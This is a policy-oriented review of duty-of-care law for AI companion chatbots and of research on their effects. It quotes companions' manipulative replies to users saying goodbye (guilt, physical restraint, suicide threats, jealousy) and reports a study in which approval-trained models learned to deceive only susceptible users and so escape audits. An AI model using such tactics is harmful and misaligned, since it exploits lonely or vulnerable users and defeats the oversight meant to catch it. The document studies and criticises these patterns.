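# Duty of care and safeguards against manipulative design in AI companion services

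## What is an AI companion service, and what is a duty of care?

An AI companion service is a chatbot product that people use for a continuing social or emotional relationship, such as a friendship or romance. Some companies design and market their products for this purpose, while others offer general-purpose assistants that some people use for companionship. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to others. Drivers owe one to other road users, and doctors owe one to their patients. The provider of an AI companion is the company that offers it and controls its design, even if another company trained the underlying model. Legislators, courts and scholars disagree about whether providers owe their users a duty of care and what it would require.

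### What makes a chatbot a companion

AI companions run on large language models, the kind of text-generating system behind ChatGPT. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) describes companion chatbots as conversational agents for sustained social interaction, usually with a persistent persona. The provider creates the persona by retraining the model or by writing standing instructions that the model receives with each user message. The companion keeps the same personality from day to day, remembers personal details and expresses affection. Many products also send messages unprompted. Avatars, voices and romantic or sexual chat are common features.

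Replika gives each user one companion to name and shape, and its website introduces it as "The AI companion who cares". Character.AI offers a large cast of characters, many of them written by other users. *Social AI Companions*, from the Youth AI Safety Institute, an arm of the American nonprofit Common Sense Media, reports that characters on products like these often described themselves to testers as real and as eating or sleeping. The research that Fraser and colleagues review suggests that users typically know no person is there but become attached anyway. Many begin with a practical task and only later pursue the relationship.

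A general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini exists mainly to answer questions and help with work, but the line between these chatbots and companion services is not firm. *Counterfeit Companionship* (Claypool, 2026), a report for the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, describes how users who had grown attached to GPT-4o protested when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025. The company restored the old model for those who paid, and later let users pick a personality for the newer one, such as "Friendly" or "Quirky". Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is a general assistant that also has a companion mode for paying subscribers, in which an animated character called Ani greets the user as "my favorite person".

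JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, rejects the distinction as a basis for policy. It argues that the risks come from the language model and from design features such as flattery and humanlike manners, which appear in products regardless of their label. That seems right about where harm can arise, but a law fully based on this argument would cover nearly every chatbot on the market, including ones that almost nobody confides in.

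### Who uses them

Published estimates of companion use range from 4% of American adults to 72% of American teenagers, mostly because pollsters counted different things.

Pew's figures are the narrowest. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that 49% use chatbots. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 10% of adults, and one in five of those under 30, have used a chatbot for emotional support or advice, while 4% of adults have used one for companionship. JCOTS gives 14% for the two uses combined, apparently by adding the 10% and 4%, which would count anyone who answered yes to both questions twice.

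*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports a much larger figure, 27% of adult internet users. This includes everyone who had used a language model in the previous six months for any of seven purposes, one of which was amusement. Of this group, 66% had used AI to entertain themselves, 20% had turned to it when lonely and 9% had used it for romantic chat. About 5% of all adult internet users had therefore sought company from AI when lonely and about 2% had sought romance, which is not far from Pew's 4%.

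In the Elon survey, 83% of the same group had used ChatGPT and only 8% had used Character.AI. The researchers recruited people who use assistants like ChatGPT, so they may have missed some who use only a dedicated companion app. Even so, most companionship with AI seems to take place on products that weren't built for it. In this group, 31% call their chatbot a friend.

Romantic use is probably more common among young people. KSL's *Secret soulmates?* describes a survey in which Brigham Young University's Wheatley Institute and the Institute for Family Studies questioned 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married. About one in seven said they regularly interact with an AI romantic companion.

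The figures for teenagers vary even more. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in the autumn of 2025 and found that 64% use chatbots, 16% have had casual conversations with one and 12% have sought emotional support or advice from one. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) found that 37% of the AI users aged 9 to 17 in its March 2026 survey had discussed their feelings or personal problems with AI, which works out at about a third of all children of that age. Its question was broader, because a child can mention a quarrel to a chatbot without looking to it for support. When asked whom they would go to first with such a problem, 56% of all the children chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot.

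In a 2025 Common Sense Media survey, 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion at least once, and 52% were regular users. According to The Post Millennial, the definition shown to respondents also included assistants like ChatGPT and Claude when someone used them as companions. The 72% figure is therefore a poor measure of how many teenagers use Replika or Character.AI.

Younger children use chatbots too. The most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13, but *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026) reports that 36% of nine-year-olds have used one. The best recent source on use outside the United States is a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% of them had used AI as a companion.

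### How providers earn money

Most people can start using an AI companion for free. Character.AI and OpenAI both offer free versions, and Meta has put companions on Facebook and Instagram. Companies earn revenue from subscriptions, in-app purchases and, on some services, advertising, each of which ties income to use in a different way.

Subscribers pay the same fee whether they talk for ten minutes or ten hours, and those who talk more cost the provider more in computing power. But the provider relies on renewals, and someone who talks to a companion every evening is less likely to cancel than someone who has forgotten the app, so time spent matters as a sign of attachment. Revenue from purchases inside the app, such as outfits for an avatar or extra images, is tied more closely to use because each session is another chance to sell. Advertising revenue is tied to use directly, because more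 minutes leave room for more adverts.

Companion apps still earn little money. Claypool cites the market research firm Appfigures, which counted at least 337 revenue-earning companion apps worldwide and 118 million downloads in 2024, and projected revenue of just over $120 million in 2025. That is roughly a dollar per download, though the years differ, so most people who try a companion app probably pay little or nothing, and the business depends on a committed minority. Claypool also reports that Character.AI users spend as much as 93 minutes a day on the app on average, 18 more than TikTok users spend on TikTok.

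Claypool concludes that companies have a strong incentive to maximise the number of users, the time they spend and the personal information they give away. Public Citizen campaigns for restrictions on these products, but the point about time doesn't depend on its politics, because it follows from the way the companies charge. Showing how a particular provider has acted on this incentive requires evidence about its designs.

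### Why legislatures took it up

Several deaths brought the subject to lawmakers' attention. Fraser and colleagues name Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who killed himself after a long romantic exchange with a Character.AI companion, and Adam Raine, who died after extensive conversations with ChatGPT. A Belgian father had died earlier, after a companion on the app Chai reinforced his suicidal thoughts. Families sued Character.AI and OpenAI. Between August and November 2025, New York, California and Australia introduced enforceable rules. In 2026, by JCOTS's count, legislators in more than 30 US states introduced almost 100 chatbot bills, and 16 states had passed laws by the end of July. Several states concentrated on minors because a White House executive order discouraged states from passing onerous AI laws but made an exception for child safety.

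Fraser and colleagues think the new rules, which mostly target particular harms, do little to limit providers' power over their users. They propose a general, open-ended duty of care.

### The four elements of negligence

The duty of care comes from the law of negligence, under which someone who carelessly injures another person must pay compensation. A claimant has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

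The operator owes swimmers a **duty** of reasonable care because it invites them into the water, controls the premises and knows that people can drown. Not everyone has such a duty. In most of the United States, a passing stranger who sees a swimmer in trouble has no legal obligation to help.

**Breach.** The operator breaches the duty by doing less than a reasonable operator would have done. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this test as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). An operator should take a precaution when B < P × L, where B is the burden of taking it, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a self-closing gate costs $500 a year. Without it, a toddler has a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of getting in and drowning, and a court would value that loss at $10 million. The expected loss is $5,000 a year, ten times the price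 of the gate, so an operator who goes without one is careless. Courts seldom do this calculation, but they do weigh these factors against each other.

The duty covers only foreseeable harm, meaning harm that a reasonable operator would have anticipated at the time of the decision. What is foreseeable depends partly on what the operator knew about its customers. An operator running a pool session for beginners, for example, has to plan for people who cannot swim. According to a Harvard case study cited by Claypool, Replika's internal research showed that its heavy users tended to be people struggling with problems such as bipolar disorder, trauma, divorce or job loss, and its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, spoke of the risks of "catering to people on the edge". A provider that has learned this about its heaviest users would find it hard to argue later that harm to a fragile user was unforeseeable.

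**Causation** means that the breach must have brought about the harm. If the lifeguard was missing but the swimmer died of a heart attack that no lifeguard could have reversed, the claim fails. The link must also be close enough that holding the operator responsible is fair. Causation is likely to be the hardest element to prove in companion cases, because a person who dies after months of conversation may have been ill or desperate before the first message. Fraser and colleagues themselves say that the known deaths do not establish a general causal link between companion use and extreme outcomes.

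**Damage.** The claimant must have suffered a loss that the law recognises. A swimmer who goes under but gets home unhurt has no claim, however negligent the pool's operator was. Courts compensate bodily injury more readily than distress alone. Some of what worries critics of AI companions, such as a teenager's lost evenings or neglected friendships, may not count as damage.

A legislature can also write a duty of care into a statute and have a regulator enforce it. The regulator can then fine a pool operator for not providing a lifeguard even if nobody has drowned, whereas a negligence claim for damages requires an injury.

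### Specific rules, product liability and loyalty

A specific statutory rule requires the operator to take a defined step, such as putting up a fence of a certain height, so everyone can see in advance whether the operator has complied. But the rule covers only the hazards its drafters thought of, and a pool with a perfect fence may have a lethal drain. A duty of care would cover the drain too, but the operator has to judge how much precaution is enough, and a court may disagree years later.

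Product liability focuses on the condition of the product. If a swimmer is hurt because a drain cover broke, the maker of the cover may have to pay for a manufacturing defect even if it took every care in the factory. A claimant can also challenge the design or the lack of a warning. In American design cases, the argument often comes close to negligence, because it depends on whether a safer design was available at reasonable cost. For chatbots, a preliminary dispute is whether software that generates conversation is a product or a service, since these rules may not apply to services.

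A duty of loyalty goes further than a duty of care because it requires one party to put the other's interests before its own. Trustees owe this duty to beneficiaries, and lawyers owe it to clients. The pool operator does not owe it to swimmers, so it may promote season tickets to people who will hardly ever swim, as long as the water is safe. The law imposes a duty of loyalty mainly where one person confides in another and depends on that person's judgement, so some people think it suits AI companions. In the Elon University Imagining the Digital Future Center survey, 39% of the companion users had told an AI things they would not tell other people. A provider with only a duty of care could keep promoting its annual plan to a lonely user whom the product was not harming, but a duty of loyalty would require it to consider whether the plan was good for that user and stop selling it to them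 if it was not.

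## How do companion products keep people talking?

The best evidence on how companion services prolong conversations comes from the moment when a user says goodbye. Some users tell the companion they are leaving, as they would tell a friend. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, searched three collections of chatbot conversations for phrases such as "goodbye" and "ttyl". They found farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations, depending on the collection. Among some of the longest conversations, more than half included one. A provider can therefore often tell that a session is about to end, especially with its keenest users.

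A farewell tactic is an emotional appeal that a companion makes when a user says goodbye and that delays the user's exit. De Freitas and colleagues class it as a dark pattern, an interface feature that steers users into choices that serve the company against the users' own interests.

### An audit of 1,200 goodbyes

Researchers tested six popular companion apps from the Google Play Store, with OpenAI's GPT-4o playing the user. After four exchanges of small talk, GPT-4o sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and the researchers saved the companion's reply. They did this 200 times on each app. Two of the researchers then sorted the replies into six tactics and agreed almost every time.

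Researchers found tactics to keep users from leaving in 59% of replies to goodbyes on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. They found none on Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation.

The paper's headline figure of 37.4% is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish would lower it to 31.2%. An earlier version of the abstract gave 43%, which some press coverage may still repeat, but the October 2025 version gives 37%. The spread between apps matters more than the average, since PolyBuzz's rate was more than four times Chai's although both offer much the same thing.

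The rate also depends on what counts as manipulative. The most common tactic, at 34% of the flagged replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Some readers may consider this harmless, since polite hosts say the same to departing guests, and excluding these replies would lower the five-app average to about 25%. The other tactics are harder to excuse. Some replies implied that the companion would suffer if abandoned, and others described it physically holding the user back.

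### What the tactics do to people

To find out whether these replies work, De Freitas and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,161 US adults. Each participant chatted for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion the team had built on GPT-4. The team then used a pop-up to tell participants that the required time was over and ask them to send one of three ready-made farewells. Jessie's reply depended on which of six groups the participant was in. Participants could then leave, or stay for up to ten more minutes.

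| Tactic | Share of flagged replies in the audit | Jessie's answer in the experiment | Average messages sent afterwards | Average seconds spent afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | – | "Goodbye and take care. I hope you have a calm and peaceful day" | 0.23 | 16 |
| Fear of missing out | 16% | "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 3.60 | 98 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | 13% | Grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going." | 1.59 | 63 |
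| Pressure to respond | 20% | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave? I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.46 | 55 |
| Premature exit | 34% | "You're leaving already? We were just starting to get to know each other!" | 0.98 | 43 |
| Emotional neglect | 21% | "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | – | – |

The audit shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies combined two tactics.

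All five tactics kept people longer than the plain goodbye did. The abstract's claim that they raised engagement "by up to 14×" is based on the fear-of-missing-out group, whose members sent an average of 3.37 more messages than the control group. That is more than 14 times the control group's average of 0.23, a base so small that at least three-quarters of that group must have sent nothing. In absolute terms, the tactic gained a few very short messages and 82 seconds. A user who said goodbye once a day would lose about eight hours a year to it if the effect never wore off.

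The comparison probably also overstates the hook's effect. Jessie's plain goodbye closes the conversation, while "one more thing" signals news that the user can get only by writing back. A harmless question about weekend plans might also have drawn an extra message or two, but no group in the experiment received one. The researchers read 50 of the continued conversations from the fear-of-missing-out group and found curiosity in every one, in replies like "Sure what is it?"

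Participants also rated how they had felt when they read Jessie's answer. Curiosity statistically explained part of the fear-of-missing-out effect. Anger was associated with more messages and more words under every tactic, but not with more time, which is consistent with people telling the chatbot off and then leaving. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects. In the continued conversations that the team read across all five tactics, about 43% of participants answered politely and 75% repeated that they were leaving.

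This analysis relies on feelings that people report afterwards, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison between groups. But a second experiment, with 1,160 people, supports the point about enjoyment. Participants who received the hook were clearly more curious than those who received a plain goodbye, yet both groups rated how enjoyable it would be to continue at roughly 57 out of 100. The hook worked just as well after five minutes of chat as after 15.

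The last experiment examined how the tactics might hurt a company. The team showed 1,137 people a short exchange from an invented app and asked whether they would consider giving it up. On a 100-point scale, this intention averaged 46 after a neutral goodbye, 74 after the arm-grabbing message and 70 after "I exist solely for you". Those two messages also made people more inclined to warn others about the app and to think the company deserved to be sued. The fear-of-missing-out hook, which held people longest, did not detectably raise any of these measures.

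The results suggest that the market might punish crudely manipulative companions without help from the law. In Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, a podcast for Tech Policy Press, De Freitas argues that the tactics people fail to notice are the most worrying, and that regulators may need to decide which are acceptable. "Fail to notice" is a little strong, because participants in the last experiment, when asked, rated the hook as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. They just didn't hold it against the company. Noticing may still offer some protection. De Freitas (2026), in the abstract of a webinar also called *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, reports that people who perceive a manipulative intent are less likely to keep talking out of curiosity.

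The participants in all of these experiments were paid adults. Those in the first two talked with Jessie once and said goodbye because a pop-up prompted them to, and those in the last one only read an exchange. Someone who has confided in a companion for a year might find "please don't leave" much harder to ignore, or might have learned to skip past it. The audit has a similar limitation, since its companions had only four messages of history with their "user".

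### Inside longer relationships

In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) studied people with longer histories with AI companions. They interviewed 16 young adults from seven countries who were or had been in a romantic relationship with one. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chat logs, so the researchers could read some of the companions' messages instead of relying only on participants' memories.

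Relationship-based deceptive patterns are interface patterns that "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships" so that users serve the product's interests rather than their own. They include more than farewell tactics, because the appeal can come at any time. They also predate AI companions, and one early example is the opt-out button with a label that shames whoever clicks it.

Many of the examples involve a companion that seems to need looking after. After one woman said good morning to her companion on the app Maoxiang and told him she loved him, he asked her over and over whether she really did. When a man told ChatGPT that he was tired of studying, it asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He immediately asked what was wrong. Other companions kept the conversation going by ending message after message with a question.

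Some examples are uglier. One participant's Character.AI companion sent notifications to her phone while she was visiting her boyfriend, asking why she was with someone else. Another participant tried to break up with a Character.AI character, which replied, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." The reply frightened her enough to put her off AI relationships.

The clearest link between keeping people talking and revenue comes from BIMOBIMO, a companion app. One woman's companion there would block her after an argument, and she would have to win him back. Making up often used up her daily allowance of free messages, and she then had to pay for more.

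Chen and Hiniker conclude that companions "are designed to hold onto their users". Their evidence shows what the companions wrote, but not why. They had no access to the companies, and 6 of the 16 participants were dating general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek. The study also can't show how common these messages are, because participants chose which excerpts to share and the researchers found some of them through their public posts about their relationships. Not all the messages encouraged users to keep talking to the companion. A Replika companion that reassured a lonely student with "you have me" also told her that it might be good to go out and talk to people.

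### Attachment and caregiving

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) uses attachment theory to explain why people might feel responsible for a program. Psychologists first developed the theory to explain the bond between infants and their caregivers. According to the theory, people under stress seek out a figure who makes them feel safe. Attachment has four marks: people try to stay close to the figure, feel distress when separated from it, turn to it for comfort, and draw enough security from it to explore the world.

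De Freitas argues that companion users show all four, though he considers the evidence for the last tentative. On closeness, he cites a survey in which Replika users rated their companion as closer than anyone except a family member. ChatGPT users in a similar survey rated the chatbot as less close than any human relationship. On separation, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology, but less than a pet.

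Attachment would bring people back to a companion that is always available and never judges them, even if the product used no tricks. De Freitas adds a second mechanism, which he calls caregiving-system capture. People have an impulse to protect and comfort anyone who seems distressed, and a companion that claims to be lonely triggers it. A user who leaves then gives up a source of comfort and also abandons someone who appears to need help.

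People can feel an impulse to care for a machine even when they know it is one. Karpas gives the example of the Tamagotchi, an egg-shaped toy from 1996 with a digital creature that died if its owner neglected it. Owners knew it was a toy and looked after it anyway. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2018 experiment with a small humanoid robot called Nao. Participants were more likely to leave the robot on if it had fearfully objected to being turned off, and many gave compassion as a reason.

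De Freitas's own experiments offer the caregiving account little support so far. "I exist solely for you" is the purest appeal to care among the five messages, and it kept people in the conversation for the shortest time. Guilt did not explain why people stayed. De Freitas and colleagues had not expected it to in a single short conversation, because they thought guilt usually needs an established bond.

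Two testable predictions follow from this account. First, appeals to care should keep a user talking longer if an experimenter has already strengthened the user's attachment, for example through repeated conversations. Second, if companions draw people away from friends and family, feelings of responsibility for the AI should explain part of that effect beyond what the comfort it gives can explain. Nobody seems to have tested either prediction yet.

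If the account is right, providers could keep the warmth and constant availability that people value and remove only the simulated distress. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a paper on teenagers' overreliance on companions, similarly recommends that a companion not imply that it has needs the user must meet, or express jealousy, neediness or distress when the user leaves.

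### Four harmful traits

Knox and colleagues look more broadly at features of companions that could plausibly harm people. They draw on reported incidents, expert discussion and science fiction, and trace each feature back to possible causes, presenting these causal links as hypotheses. They count a companion as harmful if it leaves someone worse off than they would have been without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. The second comparison makes it easy for a companion to count as harmful, since almost any product could be better.

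Knox and colleagues discuss four traits at length, starting with the absence of natural endpoints. People move away, drift apart or die, but an AI companion can carry on indefinitely, so the user has to end the relationship. One Replika user wrote on Reddit that he had realised his companion's existence relied on his talking to her, and he worried about what would become of her if he no longer could. Knox and colleagues suggest that designers could write in a happy ending. Some Tamagotchis, for example, grew up, found a partner and left home.

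The second trait, vulnerability to product sunsetting, is the reverse problem, because a company can withdraw or change a companion overnight, no matter how attached users are. When Sony stopped repairing its AIBO robot dogs, owners in Japan held mourning ceremonies.

High attachment anxiety covers jealousy, neediness and hostility towards the user's other relationships. In the best-known case, in 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot insisted to the journalist Kevin Roose that he was not happily married because he was really in love with the chatbot.

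The last trait, a propensity to engender protectiveness, concerns how the caregiving impulse affects society. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, came to believe that the company's LaMDA chatbot feared being switched off, and he sought a lawyer for it. He lost his job after making confidential information public. Knox and colleagues worry that people might one day refuse to shut down a companion even if they believed it was dangerous. This is far more extreme than a lonely user staying up too late, but both start from the same reaction.

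### Designed, learned or copied?

De Freitas and colleagues leave open how farewell tactics arise. A company might write them into the companion's instructions, or training that rewards long conversations might produce them unintentionally. The language model might also be imitating how people write, or a user might have deliberately created a clingy character. The cause matters for a duty of care because a company that deliberately adds these tactics knows about them, while a company whose model learned them may only have failed to check for them.

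Some of what Chen and Hiniker describe must be deliberate at some level, because a cap on free messages and a system for sending phone notifications exist only if a company builds them. The wording of a jealous message may not be. Flourish's clean record proves that a companion can let people leave, but the app differs from the others in both purpose and business model, so its record doesn't show which difference was responsible.

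The best public evidence that companion chatbots learn to keep people talking comes from Chai Research, a companion company. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company made its chatbot more engaging. Chai trained a second model, called a reward model, to estimate how likely a reply was to engage the user. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote anything back. The chatbot then drafted several replies to each message, four in one reported test, and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest. In live tests, the method lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised user retention by more than 30%.

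A rule that scores each reply by whether the user answers it counts the last reply in every conversation as a failure. It marks down a gracious goodbye that gets no answer just as it would a boring remark, and it counts a hook that draws one more message as a success. A company could therefore end up with farewell tactics that no employee wanted.

Yet Chai had the lowest rate of the five apps where the audit found any tactics. The audit came two years after the paper, so Chai may have changed its method by then, or its competitors may have pushed harder for engagement. Either way, knowing that a company has selected replies for engagement is not enough to predict how its companion will respond when a user says goodbye.

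*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) reports that language models trained to earn approval, such as a thumbs up, from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive them. When only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. If the same thing happens with real users, an auditor posing as an untroubled user making small talk could miss the manipulation.

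Imitation is also a plausible explanation. Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, including novels and forum posts in which lovers plead and sulk. Bing's chatbot was a search assistant, and Microsoft had no obvious reason to want it to attack a customer's marriage. But a company can still choose what its chatbot imitates. Irvine and colleagues tried training their chatbot on ordinary conversations but found the results bland, so they used novels and other literature, which made the replies more captivating.

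Users create or choose some of this behaviour. Another user created the character that threatened suicide, basing it on a mentally ill character in a book. Knox and colleagues found a Character.AI character called "possessive boyfriend", which people presumably choose because they want one. The audit sampled popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, so the rates for those apps partly reflect the characters on offer. The choice of characters can't explain the 31% rate for Replika, which gives each user a single companion.

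Outsiders could test why companion apps plead with users who say goodbye, using fairly simple experiments. They could give the same character description and goodbye to a companion app and a plain language model. If the plain model pleads just as often, imitation is probably enough to explain the behaviour. They could also check whether companions are as needy in the middle of a conversation as at the end, which the audit did not record. Nobody seems to have measured how often human friends answer a goodbye with "already?", which would provide a baseline for the apps.

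The companies themselves hold the strongest evidence. Their written instructions would show whether anyone asked for farewell tactics. Engineers could compare a model's replies before and after engagement training, or test whether a reward model scores a warm goodbye higher than a reply meant to keep the user talking. Records of live tests would matter most for liability. If a company saw that one version of its companion kept people talking after they had said goodbye, and released it anyway, it could hardly claim not to have known the effect, regardless of where the wording came from.

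## What good and harm does companion use do?

A duty of care covers only foreseeable harm, so a provider's obligations depend partly on what is known about how companions affect their users. Public debate tends to confuse three claims. The weakest is that heavy users are worse off than other people, which could be true because unhappy people seek out companions. A stronger claim is that using a companion makes people worse off. The most specific is that a particular design feature makes them worse off, and a provider needs evidence about this last claim when deciding what to build.

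### Heavy users tend to be worse off

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 people, run for MIT and OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to different kinds of conversation. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more did consistently worse on the trial's four outcomes: loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

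This result doesn't show that heavy use does harm, though critics often cite it as if it did. The researchers didn't assign the amount of use, so on this point the trial provides no stronger evidence than a survey would. Someone having a bad month might talk to a chatbot more and also end the month lonelier, even if the chatbot had no effect. PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes a study in which students were more likely to turn to a chatbot for support when they already felt lonely or low. Frequent users in that study did not necessarily grow lonelier over time.

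Following people for longer helps a little, because researchers can see which change came first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, by Folk and Dunn, covers more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots later felt lonelier. On a broader measure of social connection, the study found only that people who felt less connected later used chatbots more. This evidence is fairly weak because the result depends on which measure is used, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* calls the study exploratory.

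*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. Use at the start of the year did not directly predict well-being at the end. The paper's claim that sustained companionship predicts lower well-being rests on an indirect link. People who used the app intensively at the start tended to do so a year later, and intensive users at that point reported lower well-being.

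The link is very small. Through this route, a user whose use was one standard deviation more intensive than average would end the year with well-being 0.03 standard deviations lower. A standard deviation measures how widely people differ from one another, and by convention an effect of 0.2 counts as small. Intensive users also spent less time with other people in person, but the team measured both at the same moment, so companions may have crowded out friends, or people with fewer friends may have relied more on companions.

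Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes another study from the same Stanford laboratory, which linked seeking emotional support from companions to lower well-being among users with small social networks. Researchers at Aalto University compared Reddit posts by Replika users with posts by similar groups and found more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts among the Replika users. The university presents this as one of the first long-term causal studies. However, the 18 companion users the team interviewed often said they had turned to a companion during loneliness, grief or heartbreak. These troubles could explain the difference unless the comparison groups had similar ones.

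### Does using a companion make people worse off?

Experiments that randomly assign some people to use a chatbot give better evidence, and the shortest ones have found that companions help. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, had people spend 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to a person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Among the 54 people who knowingly talked to a chatbot, average loneliness fell from 33.5 points to 26.8, an effect of 0.25 standard deviations. Talking to a person lowered it by about the same amount. YouTube lowered it by 3 points, which was not statistically significant, and sitting alone without a device raised it by 5. The team excluded about half of its 601 recruits for failing a comprehension check, but most of them had got one confusing question wrong, and the results held when the team included them.

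The same researchers also ran a week-long experiment with about 1,100 people. They report in To Vima, a Greek newspaper, that loneliness fell by an average of 16 points out of 100 among those who talked to a companion every day. UX Tigers, a website about user experience, points out that loneliness also fell by 10 points in the control group, perhaps because daily questionnaires made people feel cared about. That leaves a drop of 6 or 7 points attributable to the companion, about the same as after 15 minutes.

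The next two trials did not find this benefit. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 first-semester university students. Some texted a supportive chatbot every day, some texted a randomly chosen fellow student, and the rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only those who texted a fellow student became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot improved students' mood more than journaling did but did no more to reduce loneliness. The comparison with a fellow student was demanding because that student might become a real friend. The researchers stress that they found no sign of harm, and they think companions might do more for isolated people, such as some elderly adults, than for students surrounded by potential friends.

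De Freitas summarises a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with a companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion.

The strongest evidence of harm comes from France. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked half of their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the rest carried on as usual. The first group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that the AI group also ate more meals alone and saw less of friends and family, though they rated the conversations as pleasant.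 The trial's researchers set out their analysis beforehand in *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), which makes it harder to report only the striking results.

This trial is some evidence that personal conversations with chatbots can do harm. The harm may be small, since a trial with 12,000 people can detect very small changes. The trial also can't separate the effect of the AI from that of dwelling on one's troubles every day. Fréget told Osmonbekov that the conversations may prolong rumination, and a diary might do the same. A third group assigned to write about their lives would have helped settle this. Many participants would presumably never have chosen to confide in a chatbot, so people who seek out a companion may respond differently.

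Across these trials, chatbots did less good as the weeks went on, but this may be because the trials also differed in their participants, chatbots and comparison groups. No trial lasted longer than four weeks, which is short compared with the relationships that worry critics.

### Does a particular design feature do harm?

JCOTS concludes that there is little scientific evidence that design features cause emotional or relational harms at the population level. It attributes this to the newness of the technology and the number of factors involved. The farewell experiments, for instance, showed that a companion's wording can delay a user's exit, but they didn't test whether the delay left anyone worse off.

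The most direct test so far is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The team, mostly from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, isolated "relationship-seeking", their term for humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of interest in the user. They controlled it with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. By changing the vector's strength, they made five versions of the same model, from cold and formal to very warm. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

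People who used a relationship-seeking version became more attached than people who used a cold one. Their sadness when conversations ended was 6 points higher on a 100-point scale, and their desire for future AI companionship was almost 6 points higher. They also found their version more engaging, but that lead shrank from 11 points at the first session to 4 by the twentieth.

Yet warmth made no detectable difference to emotional health. The estimated effect was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05, so a large average effect over four weeks is very unlikely in either direction. The effect on social health was also close to zero.

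Averages can hide a minority who fare badly, so Kirk and colleagues also looked for individuals who grew sadder at parting from the AI while liking it less. They treat this pattern as a sign of dependency and estimate that a warm version produces one more case per 23 people than a cold one. For people who also discussed personal matters instead of politics, the estimate was one in 11. These are not clinical diagnoses. The sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so some may just have been sorry the study was ending.

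Moderately warm versions of the companion were the most engaging and produced the most attachment, while the warmest put people off. A company that tuned its companion only for engagement could therefore end up with the setting that creates the most attachment.

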